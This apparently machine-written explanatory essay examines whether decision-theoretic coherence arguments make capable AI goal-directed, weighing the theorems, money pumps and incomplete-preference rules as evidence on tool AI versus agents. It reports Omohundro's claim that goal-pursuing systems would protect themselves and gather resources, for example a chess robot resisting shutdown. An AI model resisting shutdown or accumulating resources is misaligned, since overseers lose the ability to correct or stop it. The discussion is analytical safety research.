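# Do coherence arguments make non-agentic tool AI unlikely?

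## The argument from coherence to agency, and the terms it uses

A coherence argument is an argument that a system does worse by its own standards if it violates certain consistency conditions on preference or belief. Such arguments come from decision theory and economics, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid the foundations in the 1940s. Since about 2007, writers on AI safety have used them to predict how advanced AI will behave. They reason that a very capable system will not keep making choices that defeat its own preferences, so it will come to act as if it maximised one consistent score. Some also expect such a system to pursue goals in the world at large. If they are right, advanced AI is unlikely to be *tool AI*, meaning a capable system that answers questions, makes predictions or does bounded tasks without pursuing outcomes beyond them.

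Tool AI is an old hope in AI safety. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers build it instead of AI that acts on its own goals. If the coherence arguments are right, and consistency alone makes capable systems pursue goals, this approach won't work, however carefully a laboratory designs its tool.

### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

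A preference ranks two options. Economists usually infer preferences from choices, so they would say that a system prefers the train if it takes the train whenever it could have taken the bus. Many options have uncertain results. Decision theorists call such an option a *lottery*, meaning a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of the numbers for its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

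*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) illustrates expected utility with fruit. Suppose an apple has utility 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take your apple and toss a fair coin, giving you an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of the offer is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (3 × 0.5) = 1.75, against 1 for keeping the apple, so you should trade. This case is easy because both outcomes are better than an apple. If tails gives you only one plum, the expected utility falls to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Tails would now leave you worse off, but an expected utility maximiser still trades, because only the average counts. The absolute size of the utilities doesn't matter, since doubling all of them would lead to the same choices.

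A *policy* is a rule for what a system does in every situation it could meet, and *strategy* here means much the same. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better, which is close to the definition in Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, but would have kept 8 apples and 1 orange by refusing every trade. No single exchange rate makes sense of her trades, because she gave four apples for each orange she got, then accepted two apples for one orange and three for another.

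Someone who trades at consistent prices avoids this, even if they have no prices in mind. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and there are no options in between. An observer can describe him as pricing a life at $510,000 or, equally well, at $590,000. Robert himself may find the idea of pricing a life repugnant, and just rearrange the spending until he sees no way to save more lives. An *expected utility maximiser* here means a system whose choices maximise the probability-weighted average of some utility function, whether or not the system computes one. An engineer might therefore find no utility function in such a system's code.

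### A route planner and a car that makes the trip

A route planner takes a starting point, a destination and traffic data, compares thousands of routes and displays the one with the lowest expected travel time. If the driver ignores the advice, the planner does nothing. A driverless car, by contrast, could be given a bank card and told to get its passenger to Paris by Friday evening. It would book a ferry and set off for the port. If the ferry company cancelled the sailing, the car would buy a place on the tunnel train, and if the police closed a road, it would find another. It would keep changing its plan to get the passenger to Paris on time.

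The planner is a tool, while the car is an *agent*, or goal-directed system, meaning that it selects actions across varied situations because they bring about certain outcomes in the world. Definitions differ slightly. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directedness as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, adds duration, because she is concerned with systems that pursue goals consistently over long periods. She also lists goal-directedness separately from capability as a precondition of the danger, so evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the other.

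Both systems can be skilled optimisers, and the planner may well be the better one. An observer can easily describe it as an expected utility maximiser whose utility falls as predicted travel time rises. It could find better routes than any human navigator and still only display them. A system can therefore satisfy the mathematics of expected utility and remain a tool, so an argument from coherence to agency needs a further premise.

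### Omohundro and Yudkowsky

Stephen Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on AI that could rewrite itself, was the first to make this argument. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement drives systems towards the design that von Neumann's economics describes, whatever their initial design. He explained the steps to a general audience that September, in a talk published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007).

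The older theorems begin from axioms of rational choice. Omohundro saw that an AI with a messy history might not obey them, so he began from the resources a system uses. Anything a system does uses up space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). He called anything that uses up these resources with no benefit by the system's own standards a "vulnerability". For example, a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive round the bay forever. Other vulnerabilities involve chance. A bookmaker can put together bets that a system accepts one by one but that guarantee it an overall loss. Omohundro concluded that a system with none of these vulnerabilities behaves as a rational economic agent, meaning that it maximises expected utility. Smith (2008), in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral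 behavior from unexploitability*, went through the proof and noticed that it requires something like money, which the system must be willing to pay in small amounts to move to a state it prefers.

Evolution removes only the vulnerabilities that actually cause losses, but Omohundro thought a self-improving machine would look for its vulnerabilities in advance. His example of a flaw that evolution had left in place was a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Its ancestors had never encountered a bumper. In a talk the next year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he added that the machine would fix such flaws if the repair didn't take too many resources. Critics have questioned the assumption that a capable AI would want to improve itself. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to do so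 would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own improved successor.

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one "attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world", which already makes it an agent. He argued that a system with a goal will want to be rational, and will then want to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with nearly any goal. Even a chess robot would resist being switched off, since it can't win games while it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called these tendencies drives and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. "Any design" includes neural networks, theorem provers and much else, but only when they already pursue a goal by acting in the world. The argument doesn't apply to a route planner, which falls outside the definition.

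Yudkowsky's 2017 essay concerns how a powerful AI would look to people watching it, and does not depend on the AI rewriting itself. Yudkowsky argued that if observers cannot catch the system in any self-defeating choice, they should expect it to look at least approximately like an expected utility maximiser, even if it wastes something in ways too subtle for them to spot. The argument requires only that the system's wants fit together, whatever they are. He presented his examples as intuitive grounds for thinking that coherence theorems ought to exist, with the real proofs elsewhere. Both the planner and the car could pass his test, so it does not distinguish between them.

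### The argument in five premises

Grace reconstructed the version that does reach agency, without endorsing it. Whatever you care about, you do best by maximising expected utility. Advanced AI will tend to avoid options that are worse by its own lights. It will therefore roughly maximise expected utility, and doing that is much the same as being goal-directed. The last step packs together a claim about what the system's utility function is about and another about how far the system will go to raise it. Anyone who concludes that tool AI is unlikely also needs a claim about which systems people will build and use. With those claims pulled apart, the argument has five premises:

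1. *Representation premise.* An observer can represent any system that avoids dominated strategies as an expected utility maximiser.
2. *Outcome premise.* What a capable AI maximises is a function of future states of the world.
3. *Scope premise.* Maximising such a function means planning and acting on the wider world, not only within a task.
4. *Pressure premise.* Training, self-correction or competition will make capable systems consistent and outcome-directed.
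5. *Displacement premise.* Developers will not build systems that stay tool-like, or such systems will not suffice, or agents will overtake them.

The argument starts with a capable future system. By the pressure premise, the system sheds its inconsistencies and, with them, its dominated strategies. By the representation premise, an observer can then describe it as maximising the expectation of some utility function. By the outcome premise, that function is defined over future states of the world. By the scope premise, the system plans and acts wherever doing so raises expected utility, which makes it an agent. Some systems may escape the pressure and remain tools, but by the displacement premise these are displaced, leaving few capable tools of any importance.

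The same steps apply to the route planner. Suppose an early version ranks the coast road above the motorway, the motorway above the back lanes, and the back lanes above the coast road. Its engineers fix this cycle so that it ranks all routes by expected travel time. An observer can now represent the planner as an expected utility maximiser, which is not alarming in itself. Under the outcome premise, the planner minimises the time drivers actually spend on the road. But its score could equally measure how good the displayed answer is, given the map and traffic data supplied. Only in the first case would the planner gain by sending other drivers the wrong way to clear the motorway. Even then, it might only be able to compare routes, and so never look for such moves. The scope premise is the claim that it would look for them.

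Repairing the circular ranking did not move the planner along either of these steps. The pressure premise has two parts, consistency and outcome-direction, and coherence arguments directly address only consistency. Outcome-direction has to come from something else, perhaps a training process that rewards the planner whenever its users arrive early. Shah's 2018 objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function, targets the same gap, between the representation premise and the outcome premise. If the planner still remains a planner, the displacement premise implies that its customers will switch to the driverless car or find that the planner can't do the jobs they most want done.

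### Four meanings of "unlikely"

People who call tool AI unlikely do not all mean the same thing, and the premises they need differ accordingly.

| Reading | What it claims | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | No capable system can be a tool | Representation, outcome and scope, all without exception; pressure as a certainty for every capable system |
| Unstable once built | A capable tool can exist but turns into an agent | Representation, outcome and scope for the system it becomes; pressure that acts on a finished tool |
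| Too weak to matter | Tools stay tools but cannot do the work that counts | Displacement, in the form "will not suffice" |
| Not what developers will choose | Capable tools are feasible, but agents take their place | Displacement, in the form "will not be built" or "will be overtaken" |

A single capable non-agentic tool would refute the claim that such AI is impossible, and it is hard to find a careful writer who makes that claim. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) states that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness. Grace, who argues that there is a real pressure towards agency, grants that people could deliberately build a coherent system without agency.

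Instability is the reading closest to Omohundro's thinking, and the one where coherence arguments matter most. But AI Impacts limits these arguments to entities with preferences that their own choices might thwart, and the pressure it infers presupposes some minimal goal-directedness at the outset. A planner that has no preference about when anyone arrives has no reason to correct itself, so the pressure would have to come from the people who retrain it or from rival products. Even a tool that would gradually become an agent over years of modifying itself may never do so if its developer freezes it and replaces it every few months.

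The claim that tools are too weak is about performance, and we can test it by giving tools and agents the same tasks. Coherence arguments would support this claim if a system had to be inconsistent to remain a tool, because inconsistent systems waste resources. But the repaired planner is consistent and still a tool, so support for the claim has to come from elsewhere, for instance from tasks that require acting, observing the result and acting again.

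The prediction about developers could come true even if every coherence argument failed, because companies can build agents to meet customer demand. "Unlikely" in this sense describes present incentives. These depend on prices, laws and liability, so a government could change them. A law requiring tools would achieve nothing if capable tools were impossible, and if they were unstable, it would have to provide for inspections long after their release.

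## Checking which theorem is cited and what it proves

Writers usually support the representation premise by citing mathematics, but not always the same theorems. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky names Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem as the rigorous versions of his examples. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as "the classical coherence theorem". Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief and doesn't involve preferences. Anyone who reads that "coherence theorems" prove something about AI should first find out which theorem the author means, then check what it assumes about a system and whether a loss appears in the theorem itself or only in the author's commentary.

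### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

This theorem is about preferences between lotteries, and it takes the probabilities as given. It has four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the system prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Continuity.* If the system prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse than Y.
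- *Independence.* If the system prefers X to Y, it also prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", for any Z and any p above zero.

Someone who prefers a week in Rome to a week at home, and a week at home to a broken leg, violates the continuity axiom if she would refuse the trip no matter how small the risk of breaking a leg.

A system's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the system prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The proof gives the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the one probability p at which the system is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. By independence, we can replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching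 gamble. The lottery then reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome, and this chance is its expected utility.

Nobody disputes the proof, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. That version combines completeness and transitivity into one "order" axiom, so a text that lists three axioms may be citing the same theorem as one that lists four.

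### Where the losses come in

Suppose a shopper prefers an orange to an apple, a plum to an orange, and an apple to a plum, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. A fruit seller offers to swap her apple for an orange, then the orange for a plum, then the plum for an apple, charging a penny each time. She accepts all three offers and ends up with an apple again but three pennies poorer, so after a hundred rounds she has lost three dollars.

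The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem implies that no utility function fits her preferences, because the orange's number would have to be higher than the apple's, the plum's higher than the orange's, and the apple's higher than the plum's. It is a *representation theorem*, which proves that an observer can describe preferences satisfying certain axioms as maximising the expectation of some utility function. The seller and the pennies are not part of the theorem, and it doesn't show whether someone who violates an axiom ever loses anything.

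The loss comes from a *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the system, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. A money pump also requires that the seller have the fruit and keep coming back, that the shopper's tastes stay the same between trades, and that she decide on each offer without thinking about the next.

The last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the seller will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can then reason backwards from the third offer. With a plum in her hand, she would pay for the apple, so accepting the plum would leave her with an apple. She prefers the orange she would already have, so she will refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore a good one, because it gets her an orange for a penny. She accepts it and ends up one penny poorer, with a fruit she prefers to her apple.

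Philosophers have designed money pumps that work on people who look ahead. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives such an argument for each of the four axioms. Elliott Thornley noted in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that preferences are complete, so they depend on the separate money pump for completeness. One of Thornley's commenters asked who would run a money pump on a superintelligent AI, since most of these schemes look contrived without an adversary.

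### Four more results that writers cite

Leonard Savage published a theorem in 1954 that does not take probabilities as given. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) lists its ingredients: possible states of the world, consequences, acts that assign a consequence to each state, and a preference relation over the acts. For example, carrying an umbrella is an act that has one consequence if it rains and another if it doesn't. Savage derived both probabilities for the states and utilities for the consequences from preferences that satisfy seven postulates. The preferences must cover every conceivable act, including ones nobody could perform. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) explains that Savage thought an ideally rational person could compare any two of these acts. This is again a representation theorem, and it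 does not involve losses.

Losses do appear in the Dutch book theorems. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a man has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. He thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains, and for another that pays one dollar if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells him both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so he loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If his credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from him for 80 cents and collect the dollar.

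A bookmaker can find a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together guarantee them a loss if and only if the person's credences break the rules of probability. A companion theorem shows that people are also open to a guaranteed loss if they revise their credences by anything other than the standard rule for learning from evidence. Both theorems are about beliefs, so a person whose credences meet these conditions can still have circular preferences, such as preferring apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples.

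The *complete class theorem*, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to the representation premise, because it starts from dominated policies. Suppose a walker has three policies for days without a forecast. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 to him in rain and 4 in dry weather, carrying nothing is worth 0 and 10, and wearing a raincoat is worth 3 and 5. Neither of the other policies beats the raincoat in both rain and dry weather. But if he tosses a coin to choose between the umbrella and nothing, he averages 4 in rain and 7 in dry weather, so the coin toss dominates the raincoat.

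No belief about the weather could justify the raincoat either, because it beats the umbrella only if the chance of rain is below 1/6 and beats going without only if the chance is above 5/8. The theorem generalises this. If there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the system may randomise, then a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of positive probabilities. But the theorem derives only the probabilities and assumes the utilities. The walker's 8s and 4s are utilities from the start, and averaging them over a coin toss treats them that way.

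In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that two assumptions about choices in decision trees together imply the independence axiom. A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. The first assumption is that people carry out the plans they make, which economists call dynamic consistency. The second is that a choice at any point in the tree depends only on what the chooser can still reach from there. Hammond called this "consequentialism", but Gustafsson's term for this kind of condition, *decision-tree separability*, avoids confusion with choosing actions only for their outcomes.

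Where an author doesn't name the theorem, the wording often gives it away.

| Clue in the text | Probable theorem | What the representation premise would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries with stated probabilities | von Neumann-Morgenstern | A reason why the system would satisfy all four axioms |
| Probabilities derived from choices between acts | Savage | A reason why it would satisfy seven postulates over every conceivable act |
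| Bets that lose money for certain | Dutch book theorems | An argument about preferences |
| "Undominated" policies are "Bayesian" ones | Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences to start from |
| Plans and "dynamic consistency" | Hammond | Separability, and a reason for each of the other axioms |

### Thornley's claim and the replies

Thornley used "coherence theorem" to mean a proof of the representation premise that assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies. He examined the theorems AI safety writers had cited and concluded that none is such a proof. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann-Morgenstern or Savage theorems. The Dutch book theorems don't constrain preferences, and the complete class theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

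Thornley traced the belief that such a theorem exists to Omohundro's 2007 paper. He thinks Omohundro overlooked completeness and so mistook a lack of cycles for full transitivity. The two differ when, for example, someone is indifferent between an apple and an orange, and between an orange and a plum, but prefers the plum to the apple. Her strict preferences contain no cycle, but no utility function can represent all her preferences, because the three fruits would need the same utility and the plum would also need a higher utility than the apple.

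Several people replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Oliver Habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because Arrow's theorem on combining voters' rankings has assumptions too. Another commenter preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, on which a coherence theorem links not harming yourself in some sense to being consistent in some sense. Thornley answered that the label doesn't matter, because on his definition no such theorems exist, and on a looser one they exist but don't support the conclusion people draw from them.

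Shah proved a small theorem that does start from losses. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any world to any other, and no round trip costs it money. Then if it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, someone would have to pay it to go back to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. Shah noted that the theorem assumes a form of completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds.

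By the end of this exchange, Shah and Thornley agreed that the complete class theorem proves that an observer can represent an agent as an expected utility maximiser if the agent has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies. Shah thought that writers could reasonably leave out the condition on preferences when describing the theorem in English, and that it was more important to argue that the AI would have goals at all. Thornley thought the omission serious, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what coherence arguments set out to establish. Thornley has the stronger argument, because a reader who sees only the short version will wrongly think the theorem shows that avoiding dominated strategies is enough.

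Yudkowsky was more dismissive. According to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024), a question posted on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that Thornley didn't seem to know the difference between representation theorems and coherence theorems, then sketched a money pump against circular preferences. But Thornley's argument depends on that difference, and a money pump against circular preferences doesn't show that preferences must be complete. The poster was puzzled that nobody had written a detailed refutation of Thornley in the year since.

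John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, sorted objections to the theorems into three classes: those denying that a powerful agent needs the properties in the axioms, those based on confusion about what a theorem covers, and Shah's 2018 objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. He thought Thornley's arguments were wrong in some details but close to a true and important objection of the first kind, that the classic theorems assume properties that powerful agency does not obviously imply.

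Wentworth replied to the third group that the theorems have content when the losses are in something we care about for other reasons, such as money or energy. If we assume that a faulty heater's goal is to produce waste heat, it wastes nothing relative to that goal, but the electricity bill stays the same.

### The dispute over independence

*From Axioms to Algorithms* describes independence as often the most controversial of the four axioms. The classic case against it is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In the first, option A gives you one million euros for certain, while option B gives you an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people choose A. In the second, option C gives you an 11% chance of one million and option D a 10% chance of five million, with nothing otherwise. Most people choose D.

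No utility function allows both choices. Let *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the utilities of one and five million, and give nothing a utility of 0. If you prefer A, then *u*(1) > 0.89*u*(1) + 0.10*u*(5), so 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5). If you prefer D, then 0.10*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1). In each problem, both options give the same outcome with 89% probability. The problems differ only in that outcome, which is a million in the first and nothing in the second, and independence requires that it not affect your choice.

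Allais's figures also show how Hammond's proof works. Suppose a draw gives a woman an 11% chance of reaching a table, where she can take one million or accept a 10/11 chance of five million. Otherwise she gets a consolation prize. If that prize is a million, planning to take the million at the table amounts to A and planning to gamble amounts to B. If it is nothing, the same plans amount to C and D. With the usual preferences, she plans to take the million in the first case and to gamble in the second. But by separability, a consolation prize she can no longer win doesn't affect her choice at the table, so she does the same thing in both cases and breaks one of her plans. A trader who knows which plan she will break can charge her a fee to adopt it and another to abandon it.

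*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, accepts this proof but rejects separability. The woman could pick the best plan for the whole tree and stick to it, even when another option looks better at the table. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*, and it leaves the trader with nothing to sell her. Independence is therefore sufficient but not necessary for avoiding this kind of pump.

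In the comments, Thornley raised a problem from Gustafsson's book. At the table, a resolute chooser either acts against her current preferences or has changed them, and changing them doesn't vindicate her original preferences. The essay had also recommended *sophisticated choice*, which means predicting your later choices and planning around them. Thornley pointed out that sophisticated choosers can still end up paying for something they could have kept for free, and the author conceded this.

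Another commenter questioned the essay's main example, an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth. When gains compound, she behaves exactly like someone maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, whose preferences satisfy independence. The author replied that the two behave differently when gains add up instead of compounding.

Thornley also defended the axiom by redescribing the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million may be more painful than winning nothing in a lottery you expected to lose. If these are different outcomes, the people in Allais's experiment haven't violated independence. The essay's author objected that anyone could excuse any pattern of choices this way, so the axiom would rule nothing out.

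Gelman and Mikhaeil argued in 2025 that utilities that depend on what would have happened under a different decision violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and can lead to money pumps. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that the axioms hold for such utilities once each outcome includes the results of the decisions not taken. Whether a system violates the independence axiom can therefore depend on how finely we describe its outcomes. That choice of description also affects what its utility function is about.

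A prediction about AI doesn't depend on whether resolute choice is rational, which philosophers may never agree on. Thornley drew this distinction in 2023, when he and Gustafsson disagreed about the money pump for completeness. Gustafsson was defending separability as a requirement of rationality, while Thornley asked whether advanced AI systems would choose that way. A program that stores a plan and carries it out is easy to write. If its plans are good, it can avoid this pump and still violate independence.

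### A dominated act with the same expected utility

Li and Yang's 2026 result concerns the opposite direction, showing that a system an observer can represent as an expected utility maximiser may still be indifferent between an act and a better one. Shuo Li presents the proofs, which are joint work with Jingni Yang, in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*. The proofs depend on Savage's probabilities being *finitely additive*, meaning that for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Most of modern probability theory uses *countable additivity*, which extends this rule to infinite sequences of events.

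Suppose the states of the world are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Savage's axioms then imply that each number has probability zero, while all the numbers together have probability one. Finite additivity permits this because it never requires finitely many zeros to add up to one. Adding 1 to any act's utility in state 1, 1/2 in state 2, 1/3 in state 3 and so on gives a new act that is better in every state.

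But the first thousand states have a combined probability of zero, and in all later states the improvement is less than 1/1000. The gain in expected utility is therefore at most 1/1000. The same reasoning with the first million states gives at most 1/1,000,000, and so on, so the gain is zero. An expected utility maximiser is therefore indifferent between the two acts.

The example fails under countable additivity because the probabilities of the single numbers would have to add up to one. At least one number would then have a positive probability, so the improved act would be preferred. Li and Yang prove that every preference relation satisfying Savage's axioms contains such a tie when there are countably many states. For larger infinite sets, they need an extra assumption from set theory, the axiom of constructibility. Peter Wakker had found a related failure in 1993, and Maxwell Stinchcombe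 had found a specific example in 1997.

*Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) lists several ways to avoid the problem: requiring countable additivity, adding a separate axiom that forbids dominated acts, or restricting the acts, consequences or states. Li objects that countable additivity leaves some events without a probability and some acts unranked, whereas Savage wanted to cover all events and acts. He also notes that the result is not a money pump and that its implications for AI are speculative.

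The tie itself is probably harmless for real machines. A computer can distinguish only finitely many states of the world, but Savage's postulates require infinitely many, so neither his theorem nor Li and Yang's applies to it exactly. Applying Savage's theorem to actual AI systems therefore requires a further theorem for systems that satisfy the axioms approximately. Wentworth wrote in his 2024 answer that he knew of no such theorem.

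## Checking whether preferences must be complete

The representation premise depends most on completeness, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume it.

A system can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, and completeness rules this out. A system facing two options has to do something, but that doesn't show that its preferences are complete. If it always takes the same option, it seems to prefer that one, but if it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, it could either be indifferent or lack a preference.

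### Indifference and gaps

Thornley distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap* by slightly improving one option. A woman who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But if she can't say whether she would rather have a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, she probably still can't say when a dollar is added to the egg. She then has a preferential gap, because if she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg.

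Some people doubt that gaps exist because they think the dollar does tip the balance, but by too little for her to notice. That may be true of people, but a programmer can easily write a gap into a machine. Suppose a route planner ranks one route above another only if it is better on time or price and no worse on the other. A toll road takes 60 minutes and costs ten euros, while a free road takes 90 minutes, so the planner ranks neither above the other. If the toll road improves to 59 minutes, the planner still doesn't rank it above the free road.

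No utility function can represent this planner's preferences, because it would have to assign the free road the same value as both versions of the toll road, while assigning those two versions different values.

### The trades that end in a loss

Suppose the woman owns the egg in its original case. She prefers it to the egg without the case, and she has a gap between the album and either version of the egg. A trader offers her the album for the egg and case. She has no preference against this, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg, without its case, for the album, and again she may accept. She now has the egg without its case, which she likes less than what she started with. In the usual notation, she swapped A for B, then B for A-minus.

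The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this sequence in 1997, and Gustafsson used it in 2022 to argue for completeness. This sequence is a weaker money pump than the fruit seller's, because a shopper with circular preferences wants every swap and will pay for it. The woman doesn't want either swap, so she could refuse one without going against her preferences and lose nothing. Decision theorists call a money pump *forcing* if the victim's preferences require them to take every step, and *non-forcing* if the victim may take every step but doesn't have to.

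Gustafsson thinks it is enough that her preferences allow the loss. His argument, like Hammond's proof, assumes decision-tree separability. When the trader makes his last offer, the woman can no longer get the egg in its case, so that option can't count against taking the egg alone. She has no preference between the egg alone and the album, so she may take either. She may also make the earlier swap. Her preferences therefore allow her to end up with something worse than she started with, even if she knows both offers in advance. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences don't have such gaps.

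### A rule that blocks the loss

Thornley's answer is that an agent should never take an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the woman still gives up the egg in its case for the album. When the trader then offers her the egg alone, she refuses, because she remembers turning down the egg in its case, which she prefers to the egg alone. She ends up with the album, which she does not consider worse than what she started with.

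The rule didn't make her act against any preference, because she had none between the album and the egg alone. Thornley proves that this holds generally if the system's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. To force a system to act against a preference, the rule would have to forbid an option for being worse than something the system turned down earlier, and leave only options worse than the forbidden one. By transitivity, everything on offer would then be worse than what the system turned down. But a system that looked ahead would have foreseen this and kept the better option.

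A system that doesn't know which trades it will be offered can still lose. It might give up the egg in its case, expecting to get the album, and then find that the trader has only the egg without the case. But a system with complete preferences would make the same mistake, so the loss comes from the system's lack of information rather than its incomplete preferences.

The rule violates separability. Someone who was given the album and never owned the egg may trade the album for the egg alone, while the woman in the example may not, though both face the same options. Gustafsson can call this irrational, but a program can easily keep a list of the options it has refused. A trader can't make money from a system that uses such a list to follow the rule, so the money pump gives no reason to think a capable system would fill the gaps in its preferences. Training might fill them for other reasons.

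### What Petersen proved

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a similar rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, and proves theorems about it. At each point, the system rules out any plan that is worse than another still open to it, then any remaining plan that was worse than one available earlier. It may follow any plan that is left. The woman holding the album would keep it, because she could earlier have had the egg in its case, which is better than the egg alone.

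Petersen's rule requires only that the system's preferences never form a cycle containing a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. A system that meets this condition is safe from forcing money pumps even if it never looks ahead, as long as chance plays no part. If it plans ahead with the rule, it never follows a plan worse than another it could have followed.

A possible drawback is that the rule could fill the gaps in the woman's preferences. Once she has made the first swap, she always keeps the album, just as she would if she preferred it to the egg alone. If every trade adds a commitment like this, a system might eventually behave as though its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this *trammelling*.

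Petersen and Eric Chen argue that trammelling doesn't occur in decision trees that the system knows in full. They imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it has set off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. The argument is conceptual, and Petersen warns that sceptical readers may not accept it.

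The theorems about trammelling cover trees with branches the system hadn't thought of. Discovering these branches can close some gaps, but only if they lead to new options. Even then, there is a limit when the options are sorted into groups so that the system can compare any two in the same group but none across groups. Petersen proves that at least one option in each group stays open, however many choices the system makes. The two versions of the egg form one group and the album another, so the woman may come to refuse the egg without its case, but the egg in its case and the album will both stay open to her.

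| Decision tree | Does the system avoid plans worse than another it had? | Do its gaps survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Known in full, no chance events | Yes, proved | Yes, by a conceptual argument |
| Known in full, with chance events | Yes, proved | Yes, by a conceptual argument |
| Unforeseen branches, familiar options | Yes | Yes, proved |
| Unforeseen branches, new options | As far as its knowledge allows, with an extended rule | At least one option per group, proved for transitive preferences |
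| Unforeseen branches and chance events | Not examined | Not examined |

The theorem for chance events holds even in strange cases where an event's probability depends on what the system plans to do afterwards, as long as the system plans by working backwards from the end of the tree. All the trees are finite.

Petersen has shown that, in a large class of decision problems, a system can use a decision rule that avoids dominated strategies while its preferences stay incomplete. This does not show that any particular AI would use such a rule.

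### The committee and its contract

The best argument on the other side began with a defence of incomplete preferences. In 2019, Wentworth proposed modelling a system with gaps in its preferences as a committee of *subagents*. Each member has its own utility function and a veto, so the committee makes a trade only if every member gains. The planner that ranks routes by time and price works like a committee of two, where one member minimises time and the other minimises price. At the time, Wentworth thought such a committee could avoid exploitation without being an expected utility maximiser.

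Wentworth changed his mind after a discussion with Nate Soares, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains why. Their example is a committee of themselves, John and David, who must share one pizza. John gives anchovy a utility of 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. David gives mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so a committee that holds a mushroom pizza can't get to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

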